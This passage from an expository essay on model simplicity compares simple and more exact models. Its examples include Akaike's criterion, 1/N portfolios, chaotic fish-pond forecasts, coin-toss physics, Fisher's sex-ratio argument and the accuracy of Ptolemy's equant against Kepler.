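| 5 | 0.010 + 0.036 = 0.046 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.010 + 0.018 = 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 18 | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.010 + 0.002 = 0.012 | 0.004 |

The simpler model's advantage is small here. With noise included, its error for ten plots is 0.388, against 0.396 for the truer model, a difference of 2%. The advantage also applies only to predicting yields. A model that assumes the fertiliser has no effect can't help a farmer decide whether to buy it.

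The example shows that "more exact" can describe a model's form or its estimates. The model with separate averages has the truer form, because it would describe the fields correctly if given the right numbers, while a single average could not do so whatever its value. But with ten plots per group, the farmer's estimates of the separate averages are, on average, further from the truth than the single average is.

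### Akaike's criterion

In practice the farmer doesn't know β, so she can't apply the rule directly. She can't choose by comparing how well the models fit her data either, because an additional parameter always improves the fit, even if it is useless. With normally distributed noise of known variance σ², a useless parameter reduces the sum of squared errors on the original data by σ² on average, and increases it by σ² on a fresh data set of the same size. The original fit therefore understates the error on new data by an average of 2σ² per parameter.

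The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a general correction of this kind in the early 1970s. His criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data according to the fitted model. Among rival models, one picks the model with the lowest AIC. For a single effect and known noise, this means dropping the effect when b² is less than 2Var(b). The factor of two appears because b² overestimates β² by Var(b) on average.

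Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result into the philosophy of science in 1994. Scientists often choose a smooth curve that misses some data points over a bumpy one that passes through them all, and philosophers had struggled to justify this preference without assuming that nature is simple. Forster and Sober argued that Akaike's result justifies it, because families of curves with fewer adjustable parameters are less likely to fit the noise. They extended the argument to unified theories, which use one parameter where separate theories would use several. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, Norton calls their point "quite a revelation", since philosophers had usually treated simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion.

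One objection is that a modeller can manipulate the number of parameters. She could draw a curve through all 20 yields and present that exact curve as a model with nothing left to adjust. It would fit perfectly and incur no penalty. But she used the data to choose the curve, so she really fitted 20 parameters. To judge how simple a model is, one therefore has to know how the modeller arrived at the equation as well as the equation itself.

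Another objection is that the criterion doesn't reliably select the true model, even with unlimited data. If an effect is exactly zero, b² will still exceed 2Var(b) about 16% of the time, however many plots the farmer uses. Defenders can reply that the criterion is meant for accurate prediction, and that a useless parameter does little harm once its estimate is very close to zero, but then they can't also claim that the criterion identifies true theories.

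Choosing from the data also adds error, which the rule for a known β leaves out. In the trial with ten plots per group, the farmer would keep the effect only if her estimate was above 0.38 or below −0.38. This would happen about 27% of the time, and her estimate would then either be at least nearly twice the true effect or have the wrong sign. Her expected squared error, excluding noise, would be about 0.0355, barely below the 0.036 from always keeping the effect and well above the 0.028 from always dropping it. Knowing in advance that the effect is small would help her much more than choosing from the data.

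Akaike's criterion estimates accuracy only for new data gathered under the same conditions. If someone times a falling body during its first fifth of a second, the criterion will probably favour v = gt, because the effect of drag is too small to measure. But the formula fails badly over longer falls. Evidence can also support claims about causes, as well as predictions. Newton argued for his law of gravity partly from the fact that the orbits of different planets give matching values for the strength of the Sun's pull. The match is evidence that a single force is at work.

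### Dividing money equally

Small errors in many parameters can add up to a large one. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the mix of investments with the lowest risk for a given average return. The calculation requires the average return of every asset, how much each return varies, and how each pair of returns varies together. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simplest alternative is to invest an equal amount in each asset. This is the best choice only under special conditions, for instance if all the assets have the same average return and risk and are equally correlated, but like a 50-50 model of a coin, it requires no estimates.

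In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared dividing money equally among the available assets with 14 optimising models, several of them designed to reduce estimation error. Using seven sets of data, they tested each portfolio on later returns than those used to choose it. They measured the average return for the risk taken, the risk-free return that an investor would accept instead, and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures.

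Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated that the basic optimisation method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal division for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

The periods are so long because average returns are hard to estimate. If a share earns an average of 0.6% a month, with a standard deviation of 5%, ten years of data give that average with a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, roughly three-quarters of the return itself. After 3,000 months the standard error is still about 0.09 points. Optimising makes these errors more harmful because it puts the most money into the shares whose returns the investor has overestimated.

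Later research has partly confirmed the result. Changing how many months of data the investor uses, or how long she holds the portfolio, doesn't reliably make optimisation better than equal division. But in the Chinese stock market, optimised portfolios remained profitable after trading costs if the investor couldn't bet on prices falling, and most of the profit disappeared if she could. *1/N and long run optimal portfolios* extends the test to bonds and property, and finds that investors with horizons of a year or more would on average have gained by optimising. Equal division is therefore a strong baseline for someone with many assets and a short record of data, but it isn't always better.

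### Large models with constraints

The Chinese result illustrates a more general point. A modeller can reduce variance by restricting the parameters instead of removing them. The farmer, for example, could use only part of her estimated effect. The best fraction is

β²/(β² + Var(b)),

which is 0.36 in the trial with ten plots per group. Her expected squared error without noise would then be 0.024, which is lower than for either keeping the full estimate or dropping it. She has to guess β to calculate the fraction, but the guess doesn't have to be very good. If she thought the effect was 0.3 tonnes instead of 0.2, the error would still be under 0.026.

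Statisticians use versions of this method to fit models with more parameters than observations. Cattle breeders predict milk yield from tens of thousands of genetic markers, sometimes with records from only a few thousand animals. They assume that most markers have tiny effects and pull the estimates towards zero. From the number of parameters alone, one would expect such a model to fit mostly noise.

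When data are limited, there is reason to restrict how much they can change a model's estimates. Deleting a term is only the crudest way to do this, so limited data do not always justify choosing a model with a less true form. The case for deletion also weakens as data accumulate. In the farm trial, separate averages predict better once each group has more than 18 plots.

### Small errors in chaotic systems

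More data can't remove the error in an equation whose form is slightly wrong, and in a chaotic system even a slight error may grow quickly. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with an imaginary fish pond. A student models the fish density x, as a share of the most the pond can hold, with an equation called the logistic map. Next week's density is

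y = 4x(1 − x).

The true law in the story is slightly different. One can write it as a small correction to the student's result, so that next week's density is y − 0.02y(1 − y). The student is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single week. But starting both equations at a density of 0.3 gives these values:

| Week | Student's equation | True equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
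| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.905 |

Chaotic systems amplify small differences. In the logistic map, a small difference doubles each week on average. At that rate, an error of 0.005 grows to 0.64 in seven weeks.

Chaos causes the same trouble for someone who knows the right equation but can't measure the starting density exactly. She can run the equation from many densities consistent with her measurement and report how often each result occurs. Her probabilities will be sound even when a single forecast would be useless.

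Frigg and colleagues show that the student can't rely on this method. They ran 1,024 nearby starting points through both equations and counted how many ended in each of 32 equal ranges of density. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely at all after eight. By then, the student was nearly certain of densities that hardly ever occurred. When they repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen starting situations, the student's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in about a quarter of cases and were badly misleading in almost half.

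Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough to set betting odds. In the story, the student opens a casino where people bet on the density four weeks ahead, and he sets the odds from his own probabilities. If he gives a range of densities a 1% chance, he pays £100 for every £1 staked on it, which ruins him if the true chance is 20%. Nine gamblers bet by simple rules that use only the odds he offers, so they know no more than he does. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their original money. In the repeated tests, the casino started with £1 million and never lasted more than 40 rounds.

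The student's mistake is related to the problem of assigning a probability to a false model. His probabilities are correct if his equation is true, but he bets as if they were correct either way.

### How common the problem is

Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which comes from small errors in the starting conditions. They think it is widespread, and that anyone who makes detailed forecasts with a nonlinear model has to show that the model is free of it. They criticise, for example, a set of British climate projections that covered the country in 5-kilometre squares and included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They accept that human-caused climate change is real and poses risks.

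Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of these claims are overstated. As Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) summarise the reply in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, climate projections estimate how long-run averages would change if, say, the amount of carbon dioxide doubled, which doesn't depend on knowing today's exact conditions. A weather forecast is much more like the student's task.

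The fish pond example partly supports this reply. By weeks 16 and 32, the student's probabilities and the true ones look more alike again, because each set approaches the long-run pattern of its own equation. Frigg and colleagues answer that similar equations needn't have similar long-run patterns, and that a changing climate may never settle into one. Those are fair warnings, but they don't show that average temperatures are as hard to project as the hottest day in one city.

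Nabergall and colleagues also argue that the student's equation wasn't really close to the true one, because two equations can give nearly equal results after one step and still be very different. This criticism seems wrong here. The two curves are close in slope as well as height, since the correction changes the slope by at most 2% at any density.

They have a better case against generalising from the pond. Frigg and colleagues rely on mathematical results about "structural stability". A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equation leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Many chaotic systems are not. But a system can fail this test because of a single type of small change, and we can't tell from the definition how large the resulting errors will be or how soon they will appear. Frigg and colleagues concede that they have a plausibility argument,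 not a proof.

A revised version of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) grants that errors in a model's equations sometimes ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but raises the question of how common such cases are. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms fail. The pond example is enough to refute the general assumption that a nearly correct equation gives nearly correct probabilities. The risk to a particular forecast depends on the system, how far ahead the forecast extends, and how much detail it includes.

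Forecasters can partly protect themselves by being less confident. In the story, the student stops losing to any of the nine gamblers once he refuses to treat any outcome as less than 20% likely. Khovanov (2026), in *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?*, recommends adding a random disturbance of known strength to the equations of a chaotic system and running them many times. He points out that computers introduce small errors into such calculations anyway. When he solved the equations for a simple chaotic system with 1,000 equally legitimate versions of a standard method, the solutions agreed until about time 12.7 and then scattered across the system's whole range. When he added a disturbance stronger than the computer's own errors, they scattered about six time units earlier. This gives the forecaster an estimate of how far ahead she can predict at a stated level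 of disturbance, but she still needs evidence from the real system to choose a level that represents the errors in her equations.

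## What a 50-50 model explains and what it leaves out

In a coin toss, as in the fish pond, small differences at the start lead to different results. With a coin, these differences are why a probability of one half works so well.

The mathematician Joseph Keller explained why in 1986. He imagined a coin with no thickness that starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand at speed u and comes down to the same height, it spends 2u/g seconds in the air. At f turns per second it therefore makes

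N = 2uf/g

turns, and it lands heads up if N is within a quarter of a whole number.

Suppose the coin leaves the hand at 2.45 metres per second and makes 38 turns per second. It stays in the air for half a second, turns 19 times and lands heads up. At 39 turns per second it would turn 19.5 times and land tails up. It would also land tails up at 38 turns per second if it left the hand 6 centimetres per second faster.

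On a graph of launch speed against spin, throws that give heads and throws that give tails form alternating bands. As Mahadevan and Yong explain in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, these bands become narrower as speed and spin increase. A person's throws vary enough to cover several bands of each kind, so about half the throws give heads. The table assumes the number of turns follows a bell curve centred on 19, which is the middle of a heads band.

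| Standard deviation of the number of turns | Chance of heads |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 50.0000002% |

A standard deviation of one turn in 19 is a variation of only about 5%. Other smooth curves also bring the chance close to one half if they cover enough bands, though they approach it more slowly than the bell curve does. Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, trace this reasoning to Henri Poincaré's work on roulette. Mathematicians call it the method of arbitrary functions, because the answer hardly depends on which function describes the spread of throws. Keller proved that the chance is exactly one half only in the limit of infinite speed and spin, but ordinary tosses can get very close to that limit.

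George (2019), in *How does a coin toss?*, describes the same result as a loss of control. His thrower aims at the middle of a heads band, and her chance of heads falls from 1 towards one half as her errors grow. He notices that it never drops below one half, and compares this to a bias that the statistician Persi Diaconis found in real tosses. The comparison is misleading, because the bias in George's model comes from the thrower's aim and would favour tails if she aimed at the middle of a tails band, while Diaconis's bias has a different cause.

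### The side that starts on top

In Keller's model, the coin turns perfectly end over end. A real thumb usually also makes the coin spin a little in its own plane, like a frisbee, and the two motions together make it wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out that a wobbling coin is more likely to land with the same side up as when it started.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry with an arrow that sticks straight out of the coin's starting face. In flight, the coin's angular momentum points in a fixed direction. The arrow keeps a constant angle ψ to that direction and circles around it. If the arrow has length 1 and starts out pointing straight up, its tip is at a height of

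cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

above the coin's centre, where θ is how far the arrow has gone round its circle. The starting side is on top whenever this height is positive. In a perfect end-over-end toss ψ is 90°, so the first term is zero and the height is positive exactly half the time. At any other angle the first term is positive, and the starting side spends more time on top.

If the catch is equally likely to come at any point on the circle, the chance that the coin lands on its starting side is

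p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

for angles between 45° and 135°. Outside that range the coin wobbles without ever turning over. The formula gives 50.2% at 85°, 51.0% at 80° and 60.8% at 60°. From measurements of real tosses, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicted about 51%.

Older experiments couldn't test this. The statistician Karl Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000 coin tosses, and John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000, but neither record includes which side started on top. Anyone who thought of a toss simply as a 50-50 event had no reason to write that down.

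*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment. 48 people tossed 44 kinds of coin 350,757 times in total, in runs of about 100. They chose the starting side at random for the first toss of each run, and started every later toss from the side the coin had just landed on. They caught the coin in the hand, repeated any toss they failed to catch, and filmed themselves.

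The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77%, with a 95% interval from 50.60% to 50.94%. That interval is too narrow as an estimate for people in general, because it is calculated as if everyone had the same bias. Individual results ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. A model that allows for these differences gives 50.98%, with an interval from 50.50% to 51.47%. Without the four people above 53%, the figure is 50.60%. The physics doesn't allow a bias towards the opposite side. The results are compatible with this, since the interval for each person below 50% includes 50%.

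The bias also shrank with practice. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it began at about 1.5 percentage points, and that 10,000 tosses might nearly eliminate it. People may learn to toss with less wobble, although tiredness could also have changed how they tossed.

The experiment's main weakness is that the people tossing the coins knew the hypothesis, and nearly all of them had co-written the paper. An audit of the videos found nothing suspicious. In a separate informal trial, 820 people made ten tosses each and got the starting side 50.87% of the time, but that trial is too small to show a bias by itself. The videos were too poor to measure wobble, so the experiment supports the predicted size of the bias more directly than it supports wobble as the cause.

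### The cost of ignoring the bias

Someone who doesn't know which side started on top should still give heads a probability of one half. If the two starting sides are equally likely, the chance of heads is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is, even for the person who got the same side 60% of the time. In the experiment, the coins landed heads up in 50.01% of tosses. For this question, the more exact model changes nothing.

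Knowing the bias does help someone who sees the coin before the toss, but not by much. By one measure, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened loses log₂(1/q) bits, so a forecast of 50% always loses exactly one bit. If the true chance is 50.8%, forecasting 50.8% loses 0.99982 bits on average, so ignoring the bias adds a loss of about 0.00018 bits per toss. A gambler who knew the bias and bet the best fraction of her money (1.6%) at even odds on each toss would typically need about 5,400 tosses to double her money.

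The bias is also hard to detect. After n tosses, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so a departure of 0.008 from 0.5 equals two standard errors after about 15,600 tosses. For the 51% that Diaconis and his colleagues predicted, it takes 10,000 tosses.

A person who wants to estimate p may do better to guess one half than to use her own tosses. The guess has a squared error of 0.008², or 0.000064. The observed frequency has an expected squared error of about 0.25/n, which is larger until she has made about 3,900 tosses. This is the trade-off between bias and variance again, with a model that has no parameters to estimate. Between 3,900 and 15,600 tosses, the frequency is the better estimate on average, but it is usually too close to one half to convince a sceptic that p differs from one half.

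Whether such a small error matters depends on the stakes. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses, and knew the starting side each time, would win about 19 dollars on average, a bigger edge than a casino has against an expert blackjack player. On a television show where a coin toss doubled or cancelled a prize of five million dollars, the same edge was worth about 95,000 dollars. Bartoš and colleagues recommend hiding the starting side when a toss decides something important, which makes the 50-50 model correct again even though the toss itself is still biased.

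### Why there are about as many males as females

The other famous 50-50 model concerns the ratio of sons to daughters. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained why natural selection should keep the sexes roughly equal in number. Charles Darwin had published an explanation in 1871 and withdrawn it three years later, and Carl Düsing had worked out a mathematical version in 1884.

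Suppose a generation has 400 males and 600 females, who together have 1,200 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has three children and the average female has two. Parents who had ten sons can expect 30 grandchildren, and parents who had ten daughters only 20. If a tendency to have sons is inherited, it will spread, and males will become more common until the advantage disappears. If females are the rarer sex, an inherited tendency to have daughters will spread for the same reason.

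Fisher's own contribution was to put the argument in terms of what parents spend on their offspring. If a son takes twice as much food and effort to raise as a daughter, parents can raise two daughters with the resources needed for one son. Selection then favours daughters until there are two for every son, at which point a son produces twice as many grandchildren as a daughter, which makes up for the extra food and effort. At equilibrium, parents as a whole spend equal amounts on the two sexes, so the numbers of sons and daughters are equal only if both take the same resources to raise.

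Hamilton (1967) points out that the argument doesn't depend on how an animal's sex is determined, or on whether the species is monogamous. If one male in ten fathers all the children, the average male still has as many as before. But the argument does assume that males compete for mates across the whole population, that parents differ genetically in the mix of sons and daughters they have, and that the genes responsible gain equally from grandchildren of either kind.

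Hamilton shows what happens if a gene on the Y chromosome breaks the last assumption. Fathers pass the Y chromosome only to sons, so daughters do not spread it. He calculated the spread of a Y chromosome whose sperm always fertilise the egg, starting with one male in 1,000 carrying it and allowing each female two offspring. By the fifteenth generation, the expected number of females was less than one, and the population died out.

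Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, contrasted Fisher's argument with the many explanations that trace the events that actually led to an outcome. Fisher's argument shows that a population would end up with equal investment from a wide range of starting points, so a biologist doesn't need to know where it actually started. In one of Hamilton's simulations, for example, he removed nearly all the females with genes for having sons, and the share of males still returned to one half. Fisher's argument identifies the pressure that brings a population back, which a calculation of the best trait alone does not. By Strevens's test, the population's actual history makes no difference to the outcome.

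The equal numbers in humans could also be explained without appealing to selection, since about half of all sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y. But this doesn't explain why species that determine sex in very different ways also produce about equal numbers, or why selection hasn't replaced the mechanism with one that gives another ratio. Fisher's argument can explain both, provided that parents have varied in the way it requires. Sober notes that Fisher had no evidence of genes for the sex ratio, and thinks that the explanation doesn't strictly require discovering them. He seems right that the details of the genes aren't needed, but if parents had never differed in such genes, selection could not have affected the ratio.

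### The human birth ratio

About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so roughly 51.2% of newborns are boys. This is further from one half than the coin's figure, and the difference reaches two standard errors with about 6,700 births.

Long before Fisher, in 1710, the physician John Arbuthnot reported that boys had outnumbered girls in London's christening records for 82 years in a row. If each sex were equally likely to lead in any year, the chance of this would be one in 2⁸², or about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. As Sober recounts, Arbuthnot concluded that intelligent design was a better explanation than chance, and Nicolas Bernoulli rejected the argument. Bernoulli compared births to throws of a die with 18 faces for boys and 17 for girls. In a year with 11,000 christenings, such a die would give more boys than girls about 99.9% of the time, so a long unbroken run is unsurprising. The 50-50 model was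 a useful baseline for Arbuthnot because the data clearly departed from it, but he was wrong to think that rejecting it ruled out every other chance model.

Boys die in childhood somewhat more often than girls, and Fisher suggested that this explains the extra boys at birth. Parents invest less in a child who dies early, so they invest less in the average newborn boy than in the average newborn girl, and equal total investment in the two sexes requires more boys at birth. To produce a ratio of 105 to 100, parents would have to invest about 5% less in the average newborn boy. That would be hard to check, since the investment includes food, time and the delay before the next child, so the argument explains the direction of the departure from 50-50 better than its size.

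### Changing one assumption

Hamilton got much larger departures from 50-50 by changing Fisher's assumption that males compete for mates across the whole population. He considered small insects and mites whose young mate where they hatch. In his model, n mothers lay their eggs on the same host, such as a caterpillar. The males mate only with females that hatched on that host, and only the mated females leave to find new hosts.

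Suppose one mother has a share x of sons, while each of the others has a share c. If all the broods are the same size, the share of males on the host is

X = (x + (n − 1)c)/n.

The mother's success depends on how many daughters she has and how many females her sons mate with. There are (1 − X)/X females for every male, so her success is proportional to

(1 − x) + x(1 − X)/X.

At equilibrium, no mother can gain by having slightly more or fewer sons than the others. Setting the slope of this expression to zero at x = c gives

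c = (n − 1)/2n.

| Mothers sharing a host | Predicted share of males |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 49% |

When there are few mothers, an extra son mostly takes matings from his own brothers, while an extra daughter gives them another mate. For a single mother, a predicted proportion of zero sons means she should have only as many as are needed to fertilise her daughters. Hamilton lists a mite, *Acarophenax tribolii*, that typically has one male in a brood of about 14, and the brood mates inside the mother's body.

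He also gives figures for two related bark beetles. In one, whose males mate with their sisters, 18 broods contained only 21 males among 196 beetles. In the other, whose young adults leave before mating, 26 of 58 beetles were male, which is consistent with a 50-50 ratio. Fisher's argument alone can't explain the first species' ratio, and a record of each species' ratio wouldn't explain why the two differ.

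Hamilton's prediction differs from one half by exactly 1/(2n), where n is the number of mothers contributing to each mating group. Fisher's 50-50 model is therefore within one percentage point of Hamilton's prediction whenever n is 50 or more. Fisher's result is the limit of Hamilton's as n grows, so the more general model explains where and why the older one works.

Hamilton's formula is inexact too. Male wasps hatch from unfertilised eggs, which changes how mothers are related to their offspring. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived the equilibrium sex ratio both for such species and for ordinary ones. With two mothers, the equilibrium for wasps is about 21% sons, instead of the 25% given by Hamilton's formula. This correction is small compared with the fall from 50%, so someone who only wants to know why these wasps have so few sons can do without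 it.

### One half as a baseline for forecasts

A 50-50 model can be useful even for events that nobody thinks are like coin tosses. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast is off by one half whatever happens, so someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

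A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16 on average. One who says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time scores 0.33, so she would do better to say 50% every time. Knowing which side of a coin starts face up improves the score very little. If the coin has a 50.8% chance of landing with that side up, forecasting 50.8% instead of 50% improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.249936.

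A 50-50 forecast is an easy baseline to beat when events are rare. Where it rains on 10% of days, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09. A weather service that scored 0.12 there would look skilful next to the 50-50 forecast's 0.25 but would do worse than that constant forecast. The frequency of rain is the better baseline if there are enough records to estimate it.

### Mechanism and ignorance

An observer has a coin with either two heads or two tails, and she has no idea which. She should give heads a probability of one half on the first toss, just as she would for an ordinary coin, and her expected Brier score is the same. But after one toss she knows every later result. In 1,000 tosses, this coin will give either no heads or 1,000, whereas an ordinary coin will usually give between about 470 and 530.

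For the trick coin, the probability of one half describes only what the observer knows and does not explain how the coin lands. For the ordinary coin, Keller's bands explain why heads come up about half the time, and why that hardly depends on who tosses the coin or how hard. They also imply that the frequency can move far from one half if the coin turns only once or twice. Fisher's argument does not apply to individual births, but it similarly explains what keeps the sex ratio near one half and which changes would move it.

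Suppose someone always starts her coin heads up and has the average bias towards the side that starts facing up. An observer who doesn't know which side she starts with should give heads a 50% chance, but in the long run she will get heads 50.8% of the time. His ignorance justifies his forecast but doesn't explain her results. If she chose the starting side at random, her results would approach 50% heads, and the random choice would explain why.

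People often defend 50-50 by symmetry, since a coin has two similar faces and nothing seems to favour either. That argument gives the right answer for a thin coin, but its weakness shows up with a coin thick enough to land on its edge. Yong and Mahadevan retell a story in which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on the spot how thick a coin must be for heads, tails and edge to be equally likely. His answer, a thickness of 1/(2√2) or about 0.354 of the diameter, follows if every orientation in space is equally likely.

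A tossed coin can't take up every orientation, because its angular momentum stays fixed. If it turns end over end, an arrow pointing straight out of its face moves around a single circle. Heads, tails and edge are then equally likely only when the coin's thickness is 1/√3 (about 0.577) of its diameter. In such a toss, von Neumann's coin would land on its edge only about 22% of the time. We can't tell which orientations to count as equally likely without knowing how the coin moves.

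## How geocentric astronomy worked and what its successors kept

For more than fourteen centuries, astronomers predicted the planets' positions with models in which the Earth stands still near the centre of every planet's path. With the best choice of numbers, their model of Mars's orbit differs from a modern ellipse by only about an eighth of a degree as seen from the Sun.

The planets' most puzzling behaviour was retrograde motion. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but roughly every two years and seven weeks it slows, moves westwards for about ten weeks and then turns east again. Midway through the westward motion, Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky, a position astronomers call opposition.

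### Ptolemy's circles

Around the third century BC, Greek astronomers began to explain retrograde motion with two circles. The planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, while the epicycle's centre moves round a larger circle, the deferent, with the Earth in the middle. On the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, the planet moves backwards relative to the epicycle's centre. If this backward motion is faster than the centre's forward motion, the planet's motion looks retrograde from the Earth.

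Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, gave the deferent of Mars a radius of 60 units and its epicycle a radius of 39.5. The epicycle's centre goes round the deferent in 1.88 years, so it moves about 200 units a year. Measured against the stars, Mars goes round the epicycle once a year, at about 248 units a year. When Mars is nearest the Earth, 20.5 units away, the two motions are in opposite directions, so Mars moves backwards at 48 units a year. An observer on Earth would see it drift west by about 0.37 degrees a day.

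If the Earth were at the centre of the deferent, all of Mars's loops would have the same width and spacing, but the real loops vary. Astronomers therefore moved the deferent's centre away from the Earth, making it an "eccentric" circle. Loops on the nearer side then look wider and further apart. As Díez, Recio and Carman explain in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (2022), the eccentric gave the right times and places for the loops but the wrong widths.

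Ptolemy solved most of this problem in his *Almagest* by adding the equant, a point as far from the deferent's centre as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. Seen from the equant, the epicycle's centre moves through equal angles in equal times, so it must move faster on the side nearer the Earth and slower on the other side. About half of the variation we see in its speed is real, and the rest comes from our off-centre view.

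### The Earth's orbit inside the epicycle

These circles work because of a fact about adding arrows. To get from the Earth to Mars, one can go to the Sun first:

Earth to Mars = Earth to Sun + Sun to Mars.

The two arrows can be added in either order. If we start at the Earth and draw the arrow from the Sun to Mars first, its tip traces out the deferent once every 1.88 years. The arrow from the Earth to the Sun, added at that tip, turns once a year and traces out the epicycle. The epicycle of Mars therefore corresponds to the Earth's orbit, and the deferent to the orbit of Mars.

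For Mercury and Venus the roles are reversed, because the Earth's orbit is larger than theirs and Greek astronomers used the larger circle as the deferent. In either case, the ratio of epicycle to deferent should match the ratio of the smaller orbit to the larger. Ptolemy's ratios, which Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, converts into modern distances, come close:

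| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Ptolemy's ratio | Modern ratio of orbits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 22.5 | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 43.2 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 0.108 | 0.104 |

Ptolemy could measure only angles, so he could find the ratio between each planet's two circles but not how large one planet's circles were compared with another's. He also had to accept some odd coincidences. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always points in the average direction of the Sun from the Earth. The centres of the epicycles of Mercury and Venus lie in that direction too. These coincidences follow if the Earth goes round the Sun, because the Earth's orbit is then part of every planet's model.

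### How accurate the equant is

One can test Ptolemy's deferent against a modern orbit by putting the Sun where he put the Earth. If the deferent has radius 1, the Sun lies a distance e from its centre, towards the perihelion, the planet's closest point to the Sun. The equant lies the same distance from the centre on the other side. The planet's angle from perihelion is M as seen from the equant, E as seen from the centre, and T as seen from the Sun. M grows steadily with time.

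The law of sines, applied to the triangle formed by the equant, the centre and the planet, gives sin(E − M) = e sin M. When e is small, E is therefore close to M + e sin M. Moving the viewpoint from the centre to the Sun adds a further angle:

T ≈ E + e sin E + ½e² sin 2E.

Putting the first result into the second, and dropping terms in e³ and beyond, gives

T = M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M.

In Johannes Kepler's model, published in 1609, the planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To the same accuracy,

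T = M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M.

Fitzpatrick's *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) and its companion, *Model of Kepler*, derive the two formulas, which differ by (e²/4) sin 2M. For Mars, whose eccentricity e is about 0.093, the difference is at most 0.0022 radians, or about 7.5 arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. It is greatest about an eighth of a revolution either side of perihelion and aphelion. The terms left out of the formulas change this difference by about one arcminute.

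The same method gives the errors of other combinations for Mars, taking Kepler's model as the standard:

| Orbit | Rule for speed | Largest error in direction from the Sun | Largest error in distance from the Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle, Sun at centre | Uniform | 10.7° | 9% |
| Circle, Sun 2e from centre | Uniform | 22′ | 9% |
| Circle, Sun e from centre | Equant | 7.5′ | 0.4% |
| Circle, Sun e from centre | Equal areas | 7.5′, the other way | 0.4% |
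| Ellipse | Equant at the empty focus | 7.5′ | under 0.1% |
| Ellipse | Equal areas | 0 | 0 |

An eccentric circle without an equant gets the planet's direction right to within 22 arcminutes, but only by doubling the variation in its distance. The distance error would hardly matter to an observer on the Sun. From the Earth, however, the planet's distance affects how wide its retrograde loop looks, and Díez and colleagues note that the eccentric model is wrong by several degrees in places.

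The table also shows why Kepler had to give up both the circle and the equant to remove the last 7.5 arcminutes of error. Replacing only the circle leaves the error in direction unchanged, and replacing only the equant reverses it.

An error in the predicted direction of Mars from the Sun looks larger from the Earth when Mars is close. Lyra (2020), in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, plotted the equant model against the real motion of Mars and found errors of up to 30 arcminutes, or half a degree. Ptolemy could hardly have detected them, since his measurements were accurate only to about a degree by Lyra's estimate.

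Ptolemy's use of circles introduced little error because planetary orbits are much closer to being circular than to being centred on the Sun. Mars's orbit is only 0.4% narrower than it is long, but its centre is 9% of the orbit's radius away from the Sun. Fitzpatrick's *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System* (2010) therefore counts the use of circles among the model's main strengths.

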